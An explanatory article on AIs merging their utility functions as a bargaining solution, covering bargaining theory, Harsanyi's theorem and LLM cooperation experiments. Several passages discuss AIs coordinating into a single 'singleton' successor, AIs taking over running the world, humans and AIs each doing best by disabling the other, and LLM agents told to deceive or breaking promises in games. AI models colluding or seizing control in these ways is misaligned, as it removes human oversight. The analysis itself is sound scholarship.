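# Merging utility functions as a bargaining solution between AI agents

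## What it means for two AIs to merge their goals

Merging utility functions is a proposed way for AIs with different goals to settle a conflict. Two AIs would jointly build a new one, give it a goal that combines what each of them wants, and hand it everything they own, instead of fighting or signing a treaty and then monitoring each other. The proposal developed on internet mailing lists and blogs, but most of its ideas are older and come from rational choice theory, the economics of bargaining and the study of why states go to war.

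### Utility functions and their missing scale

A utility function gives every outcome a number, such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number, meaning the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show where such numbers come from. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking does not tell us how far apart the three are, so we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until the traveller finds it exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

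The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would describe the same traveller just as well. In general, if u is an agent's utility function, so is au + b for any positive number a and any number b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. A plan to add two agents' utility functions together assumes that someone can write both of them down, but the theorem does not require the function to exist anywhere inside the agent in a form that someone could copy out.

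It also follows that two agents' utility numbers are not comparable. Two travellers may agree on every choice and every lottery among the three cities, yet Cardiff may delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Adding their utilities therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides how many of one agent's units equal one of the other's. In a merged goal, the bargaining weights that multiply each party's utility must both convert between these units and set how much each party counts.

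### Bargaining and what happens without a deal

The mathematician John Nash gave the bargaining problem its standard form in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). In it, two people can both gain by cooperating, and can do so in more than one way. Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money and own nine small objects between them. Nash made up utilities for the objects, under which Bill's possessions are worth 12 to Bill and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. If they swap only Bill's book for Jack's pen, Bill rises to 20 and Jack to 9. Both would do better still with a larger exchange, in which Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. That would bring Bill to 24 and Jack to 11.

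From that point, no further change can help one of them without hurting the other, which makes the outcome Pareto-optimal. If Bill keeps the ball, the totals become 26 and 10, which is also Pareto-optimal, although Jack will like it less. The set of all Pareto-optimal combinations is called the Pareto frontier. Sensible bargainers all want to reach the frontier, but they disagree about which point on it to choose.

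The disagreement point is what each party expects to get without a deal, here 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack. Neither will accept less. Nash set the zero of each utility scale at this point, which fixes one of the scale's two free choices but leaves the size of the unit arbitrary.

Nash kept to a simple case in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent, so failed talks leave both where they started. Two powerful AIs would not be in that position, since either could attack. Their disagreement point is whatever would actually follow a breakdown in talks, and each may be able to make it worse for the other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which applies bargaining theory to the relationship between humans and AI, makes explicit that the disagreement point need not be war. Two AIs that failed to agree might carry on separately and arm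 themselves. But the literature on merging usually focuses on war, and political science has a good model of it.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treated war as a lottery that costs money to enter. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30. This range of splits exists because fighting is costly, and it is wider if the parties dislike risk. Even if fighting cost nothing, some splits would still be better for both parties if each preferred a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

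Fearon argues that deals that both sides would prefer to war nearly always exist, and that wars happen because something stops the parties from reaching one. He identifies two main obstacles. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff about them. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them. The second is commitment. A deal may be better for both today and still fail because one side would have reason to break it tomorrow. Fearon also accepted that some prizes, such as the throne of Spain, cannot be divided, but he found this explanation less convincing because side-payments or taking turns can usually compensate. Merging is mainly an attempt to remove the commitment problem by leaving no separate party who could break the deal.

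### What counts as a merger

The original definition is short. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed that two AIs create a third one that tries to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the parties are P and S, the successor maximizes the expected value of

w_P · u_P + w_S · u_S,

where the w's are the bargaining weights. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supplies the main reason for a sum, as opposed to some other formula.

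Other ways of keeping the peace leave the two agents with separate goals. A truce stops the fighting but leaves both sides armed, and it lasts only as long as neither side expects to gain by ending it. A contract binds each party to particular acts, and someone has to check that those acts take place. A division of territory lets each side do as it likes within its own borders, but what one side could have used best may lie in the other's territory. By the 1990s, researchers in automated negotiation had worked out another option. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* describes agents with conflicting goals that can bargain over the weighting of a coin, then toss it to decide whose goal they will bring about. If they cannot agree on the weighting, the world stays as it was. These agents share a plan, but each still has its own goal after the toss.

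Dai also described a variant for minds that cannot be fused. Each member of a group could modify itself to maximize the same combined function. This should work as well as a merger if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. But Dai noted that once such groups have absorbed everyone and only two groups are left, there is no third party.

### From a mailing list to the "values handshake"

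In July 2008, Dai posted a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. It started from two corporations that must choose between trading and merging, and argued that merging, relative to trading, would be easier for AIs than for firms. If so, Dai wrote, any society of AIs might voluntarily join into a "singleton", a single agent in charge of everything. Within two months, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) raised doubts about this, giving two cases in which rational AIs would refuse to merge into a successor of the proposed kind. Years later, Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

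Many people know the idea as a "values handshake", a name that comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In Alexander (2018), *The Hour I First Believed*, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would risk annihilation and divert resources from paperclips to weapons. The winner might be too weak to resist a third power, and the loser might destroy everything out of spite. If both can predict who would win, there is also little point in fighting. Instead, if they agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, both rewrite themselves into an agreed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander thought this better than giving each AI half the universe, because the successor can put each resource to the use that suits it and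 can face outside threats as a single agent.

The post, published on April Fools' Day, goes on to derive the existence of God, half in jest, from mergers across many universes, so it should not be read as a worked-out theory. Still, its passage on the handshake has become a standard reference. The discussion forum LessWrong quotes it as the definition on its topic page *Values handshakes*, which also lists later posts on bargaining.

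### Paperclips and staples: a worked case

"A 60-40 mix" could mean several things, and a numerical example helps distinguish them. Let P be an AI that makes paperclips and S an AI that makes staples, both from the same resource. If P gets a share x and S gets the rest, P's utility is √x and S's is √(1−x). Each utility ranges from 0, with none of the resource, to 1, with all of it. The square root represents diminishing returns. A quarter of the resource gives P a utility of 0.5, so P is indifferent between getting a quarter for certain and having an even chance of getting all or nothing.

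In a war, each side wins with probability 1/2, and the fighting destroys 36% of the resource. The winner takes the remaining 64%, for a utility of √0.64 = 0.8, and the loser gets 0. Each side's expected utility is therefore 0.4, so the disagreement point is (0.4, 0.4). A guaranteed 16% share would be worth the same, since √0.16 = 0.4, so both AIs prefer any split that gives each of them more than 16% to war. If they valued the resource in proportion to its amount, each would need 32% to match the expected value of war. Their aversion to risk therefore widens the range of possible deals, as in Fearon's model.

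If the two AIs merge with equal bargaining weights, the successor maximizes ½√x + ½√(1−x). An extra unit of the resource adds more utility to whichever goal has less, so the successor splits the resource equally. With x = 1/2, each party gets a utility of √0.5, or about 0.707. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | P's share | P's expected utility | S's expected utility |
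|---|---|---|---|
| War | 64% or nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss for the whole resource | all or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Merger, weights 50-50 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Merger, weights 60-40 | about 69% | 0.832 | 0.555 |

The two mergers are on the Pareto frontier, which in this example is a quarter circle (the squares of the two utilities add up to 1). War and the coin toss fall inside it. In the last row, bargaining weights of 60-40 produce a split of about 69-31, so a bargaining weight is not the same as a share. If Alexander's two AIs had valued their products this way, they would have needed to specify whether they meant weights or shares.

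The outcome of equal weights also depends on how each utility function is scaled. Multiplying P's utility function by ten changes none of P's preferences, but with equal weights the successor now gives P about 99% of the resource. S would refuse, because this leaves it with a utility of 0.1, far below the 0.4 it could expect from fighting. The even split in the table depends on the convention that both scales run from 0 to 1, which the preferences of P and S don't determine.

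The example also assumes that each AI gives itself a 50% chance of winning a war. If each were sure of winning, each would value war at 0.8 and demand at least 64% of the resource, so no merger could satisfy both.

P and S could get 0.707 each without a successor by dividing the resource in half and respecting the border. The merger does better only if the border fails in some way. Suppose that half of the resource is good only for paperclips and half only for staples, in grains so finely mixed that no line can separate them. If P and S divide the mixture equally, each can use only half of its share, or a quarter of the total, which is worth 0.5. A single successor could use every grain for the goal it suits, bringing both goals back up to 0.707. P and S could do the same by swapping grains, as long as each delivered what it had promised.

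## When merging beats trading by contract

The case for merging depends on the resources needed to ensure that each party to a trade delivers, and on the drawbacks of merging.

### Dai's comparison with companies

In Dai's comparison, two companies that trade have to bargain over each deal and enforce it, and they will miss some good deals because each lacks information the other has. Economists call these transaction costs. A merger removes some of them, since a company does not need to enforce contracts between its own departments. But the people who run the merged company still have aims of their own, such as higher pay or a bigger department. For as long as the company exists, its owners must either pay to monitor these people or put up with the waste. Economists call these agency costs.

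Dai argued that AIs could avoid the agency costs. P and S would build the successor from scratch with the merged goal as its only goal, so it would have no private aims to monitor. Each parent would need to check only once, during construction, that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Trade between AIs would still carry all its usual costs, which recur with every deal. If each successor merges with the next AI it meets for the same reasons, the end result is Dai's singleton.

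The argument probably understates the drawbacks of merging. P and S avoid many small bargains, but they have to strike one very large bargain over the weights, which they cannot correct later. The successor also has to coordinate its own parts. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that companies run by AIs that all serve one person would avoid conflicts of interest among their staff and so could grow far larger than companies do now. The economist Robin Hanson objected that agents whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. Colleagues who trust each other and want the same thing still find it hard to judge how much a request will burden someone else, and a price is often the quickest way to find out. A successor that runs a large economy may need something like internal markets, which would bring back some of the drawbacks of trade.

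### Why knowing the winner is not enough

Alexander's version of the handshake suggests that two AIs have little reason to fight if both can predict who would win. The discussion under *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives a counterexample. Suppose everyone knows that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway, which raises B's chance of being conquered to 99% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). B could instead surrender in return for compensation for its 10% chance of avoiding conquest, but once A is in control, it can take the compensation back.

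This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. He thought that to explain why states fight, we must show why a particular promise isn't credible, as well as point out that no higher authority restrains them. One common reason is that the balance of power is about to change.

P and S are evenly matched today, so war is worth 0.4 to each. Suppose that P is building a data center that will raise its chance of winning to 90% next year. War will then be worth 0.72 to P (0.9 × 0.8) and 0.08 to S. An even division of the resource gives P only 0.707, so P would rather fight than respect the border. It could also threaten war and demand nearly everything, since less than 1% of the resource is enough to give S a utility of 0.08. P can promise today not to do either, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. S may therefore do better to attack now, while war is still worth 0.4,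 even though both sides know the exact odds in both years.

If they merge today with equal weights, each gets 0.707, and no separate P remains to exploit the data center. P might have preferred to wait, but waiting makes an attack more likely. The merger has to be complete before the data center is finished.

A deal can also shift power itself. According to Wikisum's reading notes, Fearon argued that states often quarrel over resources that feed military strength, and that neither can commit to using what it gains only for peaceful purposes. Powell (2006) argued that the commitment problems Fearon had listed separately, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack, share one basic mechanism. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the idea to states and warns of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligent AI. AIs that can be retrained or given more hardware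 may face shifts in power more often than states do.

### Law, property and borders

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* argues for keeping agents separate. Hanson observed that someone who has to emigrate would hardly choose a country by its answers to the World Values Survey. They would look for a place where they can prosper and where the law limits theft and violence. Hanson thought the same test should apply to robots. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, it matters little what they want. On this view, nobody has to combine the agents' goals, because a shared law lets a paperclip maker and a staple maker live side by side.

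*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that the strong have reasons to respect property they could seize, and uses Alaska as an example. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. They don't, partly because owners who saw one group lose its property would wonder who was next. People who expect to be robbed also stop working and investing, which leaves less for anyone to buy. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AIs with property would come to rely on the property system and so would protect it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They argue that under present law humans and AIs would each do best by disabling the other, and that giving AIs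 the right to make contracts and hold property could reduce this danger.

These arguments hold only if there are many separate owners. An AI fears being robbed next only if the group robbing others might later turn on it. If that group first merges into one successor, its former members have nothing to fear from each other. Dai's claim that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves is strongest in this case, although a successor that still faces powerful outsiders would have the usual reasons to keep its word to them.

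A border is the simplest contract. The two sides lose little by using one when each can use its own share well and neither is about to grow much stronger. The finely mixed grains fail the first condition, and the data center example fails the second.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents may be able to make promises that people and states cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 each. The game changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing.

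*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes two programs that can cooperate. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players use CliqueBot, neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other would defect and leave the switcher with a payoff of at most 1. However, changing a single character in either program would end the cooperation. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no opponent can exploit it.

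Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each copy seems to be waiting for the other. The copies are built so that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists.

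In principle, such programs can do much of what a successor does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that conditional programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, even in a game played once. These outcomes include points on the Pareto frontier, but the result does not determine which point the players will choose, and mutual defection also remains stable.

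The players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. Dai thought this kind of check was harder than checking a new successor. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation, and more of that cooperation survived when the higher-scoring programs spread through the population. Two AIs with little information about each other should therefore expect less from this kind of contract.

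### What language models do with contracts

Researchers have begun to test language models in games like these. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether models can understand a strategy from its code. Models were given 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

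Agents based on the model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs to play against each other in ten runs of ten rounds. Each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that simply maximized their own score displaced both types in a second game, which involved collecting coins on a grid. The programs read their opponents' code mostly in the first round and later relied on the history of play, so much of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity.

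*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximize their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
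|---|---|---|
| Single game, no support | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with a record of their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mediator is the closest of these to a successor, because players hand their decisions to a third party whose plan they know in advance. But the players keep their own goals and winnings, and the mediator controls only one game. Contracts did better in the mixed population, but the software enforced them perfectly and at no cost, and enforcement is the cost that matters most to the choice between trading and merging.

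In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models keep promises that nothing enforces. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of colored tiles, and each move onto a tile requires spending a chip of its color. Each player lacks one color, so players can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. Across six models and 80 boards, players failed to keep 32% of these promises when they came due, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When the game's software carried out contracts automatically, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

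On boards where each player needed the other, contracts written in ordinary language and judged by another model did worse than no contract. Both players reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with an automatic one. Models with an ordinary-language contract tended to assume that it covered them and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

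All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, in games with small stakes and few moves, and none tested a merger. They give some support to contracts between AIs, but only where something other than the players enforces the terms.

### Barnett's objection

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, whose exchanges with Dai partly inspired the paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that merging will matter during the critical period. Barnett thinks the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Current AIs cannot merge their goals, and later ones will improve step by step. If so, power should concentrate gradually, giving people time to notice and respond. Barnett expects AIs to take over running the world when they coordinate only modestly better than humans do, and to work within law and trade because even the powerful usually lose less that way than through war.

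One reply is that gradual progress can still end in a merger, because several AIs could act as one before their coordination is perfect, and the limits of current systems are weak evidence about later ones. Another reply is that developers already combine models by averaging their parameters. Barnett answered that averaging is unlikely to produce an agent that reliably pursues both sets of values.

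Dai also argued more generally that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that minds which coordinate well will have a competitive advantage. Critics pointed out that selection also rewards agents that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves, and that software able to copy itself anywhere may more easily break a deal and escape punishment. Dai replied to the first point that the cooperation in question includes a mechanism to make it mutual, as a merger does.

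Barnett is right about current systems, and the board game results fit his view. His objection is weaker as a forecast, because progress by small steps can still be fast. It also doesn't rule out mergers in the long run, since AIs could start with contracts and move to mergers once they learn how to make them.

### When each arrangement is cheaper

A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the risks of a faulty successor and of war. Suppose a party owns assets worth 1,000, and trading costs it 2 a year in haggling, monitoring and missed deals. If it counts each year's cost at 98% of the year before, the total is 2/(1 − 0.98) = 100. Merging costs 20 once, to settle the weights and check the successor. If a faulty successor would lose everything, merging is cheaper only when the chance of a fault is below 8%. If the contract also has a 30% chance of breaking down into a war that destroys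 half the party's assets, the expected loss of 150 raises that threshold to 23%.

Contracts therefore work better when power is stable, when the parties' property is easy to separate, and when a court or software can enforce the terms. They also suit parties that are unsure of each other, because they can start with a small deal and stop if it goes badly. Merging works better when one side is about to overtake the other, or when the parties' affairs are so entangled that they would need a new contract every day. But it requires goals that someone can write down and a successor that both sides can check, since a party that has handed over everything cannot withdraw.

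Developers, rather than the AIs, may choose whether to merge. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers should decide before deployment, either by building separate AIs compatible enough to avoid costly conflict or by building one joint system. It considers the joint system better for the world as a whole, but finds weak reasons to think that developers would prefer separate systems.

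## Why the merged goal is a weighted sum: Harsanyi's theorem

Dai's successor adds its parents' utilities. It could instead multiply them, or consider only the utility of whichever parent is worse off. The main reason for adding is a theorem from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). Harsanyi was writing about societies and their members, but the theorem covers any group that acts as a single agent.

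Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a precise statement for a finite set of outcomes. It concerns lotteries over those outcomes, with probabilities that everyone accepts, and it makes three assumptions:

1. Each party i ranks the lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ.
2. The group also ranks them by the expected value of a utility function, U.
3. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is known as Pareto indifference.

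It follows that there are fixed numbers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on such that, for every outcome,

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …

The constant c₀ doesn't affect any choice, so for P and S this is Dai's formula. The result is surprising because none of the assumptions involves addition. The theorem depends on the shared probabilities and fails when the parties hold different beliefs.

### A proof for two parties

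The following proof adapts one from *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). It uses three reference outcomes from the example of P and S, with P's utility written first: P gets the whole resource (1, 0), S gets the whole resource (0, 1), or the resource is destroyed (0, 0). The zero of the successor's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set its utility for destruction to 0. Its utility is w_P when P gets everything and w_S when S does. These two numbers turn out to determine its utility for every other outcome.

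Take the split that gives P 36% of the resource and S 64%. Their utilities are the square roots, 0.6 and 0.8. Now compare two lotteries:

- Lottery A gives a 50% chance of this split and a 50% chance of destruction.
- Lottery B gives a 30% chance that P gets everything, a 40% chance that S does, and a 30% chance of destruction.

P's expected utility is 0.3 in both lotteries, and S's is 0.4 in both. Since both parties are indifferent, the successor must be indifferent too. Lottery A is worth half of whatever the split is worth to it, and lottery B is worth 0.3w_P + 0.4w_S. Doubling both sides gives

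U(split) = 0.6w_P + 0.8w_S.

This is the weighted sum. The same steps work for any outcome with utilities p and s, if lottery B gives P everything with probability p/2 and S everything with probability s/2. Halving keeps the probabilities from adding to more than 1. The addition comes from expected utility, which is already a sum weighted by probabilities. Pareto indifference lets us replace an outcome that serves both parties at once with a lottery that serves one or the other.

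The proof requires all three reference outcomes to be at least conceivable. Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption of this kind, roughly that one party's outcomes can be combined freely with the other's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi made it explicit only in 1992. Peitler and Schlag (2024) say in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the original proof contains a mistake, which led later authors to supply many other proofs.

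Hänni proves the theorem without that assumption. The proof treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the successor's list were not a linear combination of the parties' lists and a constant, then by linear algebra some small shift of probability between outcomes would change the successor's expected utility but leave every party's unchanged. The successor would then care about a change to which all the parties are indifferent, which Pareto indifference rules out.

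Without the assumption, though, the weights may not be unique. If S's utility is always 1 minus P's, any weights that favor P lead to the same choices, the ones that maximize P's utility.

### What makes the weights positive

Hänni points out that Pareto indifference permits a group utility equal to minus the sum of the parties' utilities, so a successor whose goal is to frustrate both parents would satisfy this condition. Stronger conditions exclude such a successor. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, distinguishes three versions.

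| Condition | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If all parties are indifferent between A and B, so is the group | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | If all parties find A at least as good as B, so does the group | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and if some party also strictly prefers A, so does the group | Positive |

S gets nothing whether P takes the whole resource or the resource is destroyed, so S is indifferent between the two outcomes, while P prefers the first. Under Strong Pareto, the successor must therefore prefer the first too, which makes w_P greater than 0. Semistrong Pareto would allow a weight of 0 for S, and S would have no reason to agree to that merger.

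*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about AI that serves many people, gives a reason why the successor shouldn't have tastes of its own where neither parent cares. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would have on reflection.) Suppose the successor likes red rocks better than blue ones, and P and S don't care. It can paint a rock red, or paint it blue and get a tiny extra chance of more paperclips and more staples. Both parents prefer blue, but if the extra chance is small enough, the successor will choose red. So if there is anything that all the parties want, a group that always follows their unanimous strict preferences must also be indifferent whenever they all are.

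No real successor will meet these conditions exactly, but Nascimento proves that small violations do limited damage. Suppose that whenever all the parties find A at least as good as B, the successor's utility for A is at most ε lower than its utility for B. Then some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the successor's utility for every outcome. If the successor's scale runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.01, so its choices fall short of the best available value of that weighted sum by at most 0.02.

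### What the theorem forbids

A successor that protects the worse-off party by maximizing the smaller of the two utilities can choose an option that both parties like less than an available alternative. Suppose it can either give each party 0.4 for certain or flip a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The certain option scores 0.4, and the coin flip scores 0 because one party ends up with nothing however the coin lands. The successor therefore takes the certain option, although both parties would prefer the flip, from which each expects 0.5. In the example of P and S, 0.4 is also what each expected from war.

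We could try to repair this rule by applying it to the parties' expected utilities, so that the coin flip scores 0.5 and wins. But then the successor no longer maximizes expected utility. It scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0 each and a lottery between them at 0.5, whereas an expected utility is an average over the possible outcomes and can't exceed the highest of them. The successor would also have trouble acting on the result, because once the coin has landed in P's favor, that outcome scores 0 and the successor would prefer to flip again.

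Multiplying the utilities fails in the same way, since the certain option scores 0.16 and both results of the flip score 0. Nash proposed the product as a rule for choosing one deal from those available. Peitler and Schlag note that the rule's choices cannot come from a group preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The parties could use the product to settle on a deal, but not as the successor's utility function.

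The theorem also forbids weights that change with the subject, such as counting P for more in decisions about paperclips and S for more in decisions about staples. A commenter on the post about CEV gives an example of what can go wrong. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150, so both prefer the breast cancer cure. Because each disease mainly affects one sex, the group might count Alice's values double for breast cancer and Bob's double for prostate cancer. If it does, the breast cancer cure scores 180 (2 × 15 + 150) and the prostate cancer cure scores 210 (10 + 2 × 100), so the group chooses the cure that neither prefers. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the same point for machine learning, where the weights must be the same in every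 state and under every policy.

Some critics think the theorem's assumptions must be less mild than they look, because its conclusion is so strong. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the theorem to holidays that differ in distance and length. If a holiday's value depends only on distance and length, and a lottery between holidays counts as having their average distance and length, then value must be a plain sum of the two. This rules out diminishing returns (a second week that adds less than the first) and interactions (an extra week that adds more when the trip is far away). The post concludes that the averaging rule is a substantive assumption, although it looks like a harmless convention.

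The criticism is right about holidays, because nobody has to care only about a lottery's average distance. It is weaker against P and S, because their utilities are defined by how they choose between lotteries, so both rank lotteries by their average utility. The square roots already account for diminishing returns, and the theorem only stops the successor from adding a second layer that neither parent wants.

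### A second route through the Pareto frontier

A separate argument for weighted sums, found in economics textbooks, assumes nothing about the group's own preferences. Each available plan is a point on a graph with P's expected utility on one axis and S's on the other. If the parties can randomize between any two plans, they can reach every point on the straight line between those plans' points. The set of reachable points is then convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

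All the points that are better for both parties than a given Pareto-optimal point lie above it and to its right, and none of them is reachable. Two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a straight line, so there is a line through the Pareto-optimal point with every reachable point on or below it. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) writes out this step for two groups. The line has the form w_P·u_P + w_S·u_S = constant, so the Pareto-optimal point maximizes that weighted sum among the reachable points. Neither weight can be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit upward and to the right.

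For P and S, the frontier is a quarter circle, and the line that touches it at (0.6, 0.8) has weights in the ratio 3 to 4. If they want the split that gives P 36% of the resource, they can build a successor that puts a weight of about 43% on P's utility and 57% on S's. The ratio of the weights is the rate at which they can trade utility at that point, where a small gain for P lowers S's utility by three quarters as much.

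Conversely, maximizing a weighted sum always gives a Pareto-optimal result if every weight is positive, but may not if a weight is 0 (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Characterizing Pareto Optima*). In the example of the finely mixed grains, a successor that gave staples no weight could burn all the grains that only S can use and still achieve its goal perfectly. Critch and Russell (2017) overlook this exception in *Servant of Many Masters* when they state that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a sum with weights of zero or more.

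Agents that stay separate also need a common set of weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies agents that try to reach a compromise across great distances, and finds that they must all maximize the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, provided their contributions are additive. Suppose P uses its resources with weights of 60-40 and S uses its own with weights of 40-60. For small changes, P can give up 1 unit of its utility to add 1.5 to S's, while S gives up two thirds of a unit to add 1 to P's. Together, these changes leave P where it was and S about 0.83 units better off. The same need for common weights applies to Dai's variant, in which each agent rewrites itself instead of merging.

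This second argument seems to prove less than Harsanyi's. It gives a set of weights for each point on the frontier, but if circumstances change, the parties might want a new point and so new weights. Suppose that P and S always want equal utilities, and that a discovery then makes the resource yield four times as many staples, so that S's utility becomes twice the square root of its share. Equal utilities now require giving P 80% of the resource, which gives each party a utility of 0.894. A successor with fixed equal weights would instead put 80% into staples, giving P a utility of 0.447 and S 1.789.

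P would regret the fixed weights after this discovery. But suppose that when the parties merge, a discovery of this size is certain and is equally likely to favor paperclips or staples. With fixed weights, each party's expected utility is then the average of 0.447 and 1.789, which is 1.118. Under the rule of equal utilities, it is only 0.894, so both prefer the fixed weights. This result follows from applying the convex-set argument to complete plans, which specify what to do after each possible discovery, as Critch and Russell do with policies. If the parties share the same beliefs, the same weights then apply whatever is discovered.

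### What the theorem leaves open

Neither argument determines the weights. Any pair of positive weights satisfies Strong Pareto, including 99-1, so the parties have to settle the weights by bargaining. The theorem also doesn't fix the scales of the utilities, so we can always rescale them and write the goal as an unweighted sum, but this doesn't show whether the parties count equally.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the group should maximize expected utility. Dai questioned this in the discussion of the post about CEV. Two parties may both prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome for certain, because the toss is fairer, but no expected-utility maximizer can strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), economists have debated the theorem's implications for equality since the 1960s.

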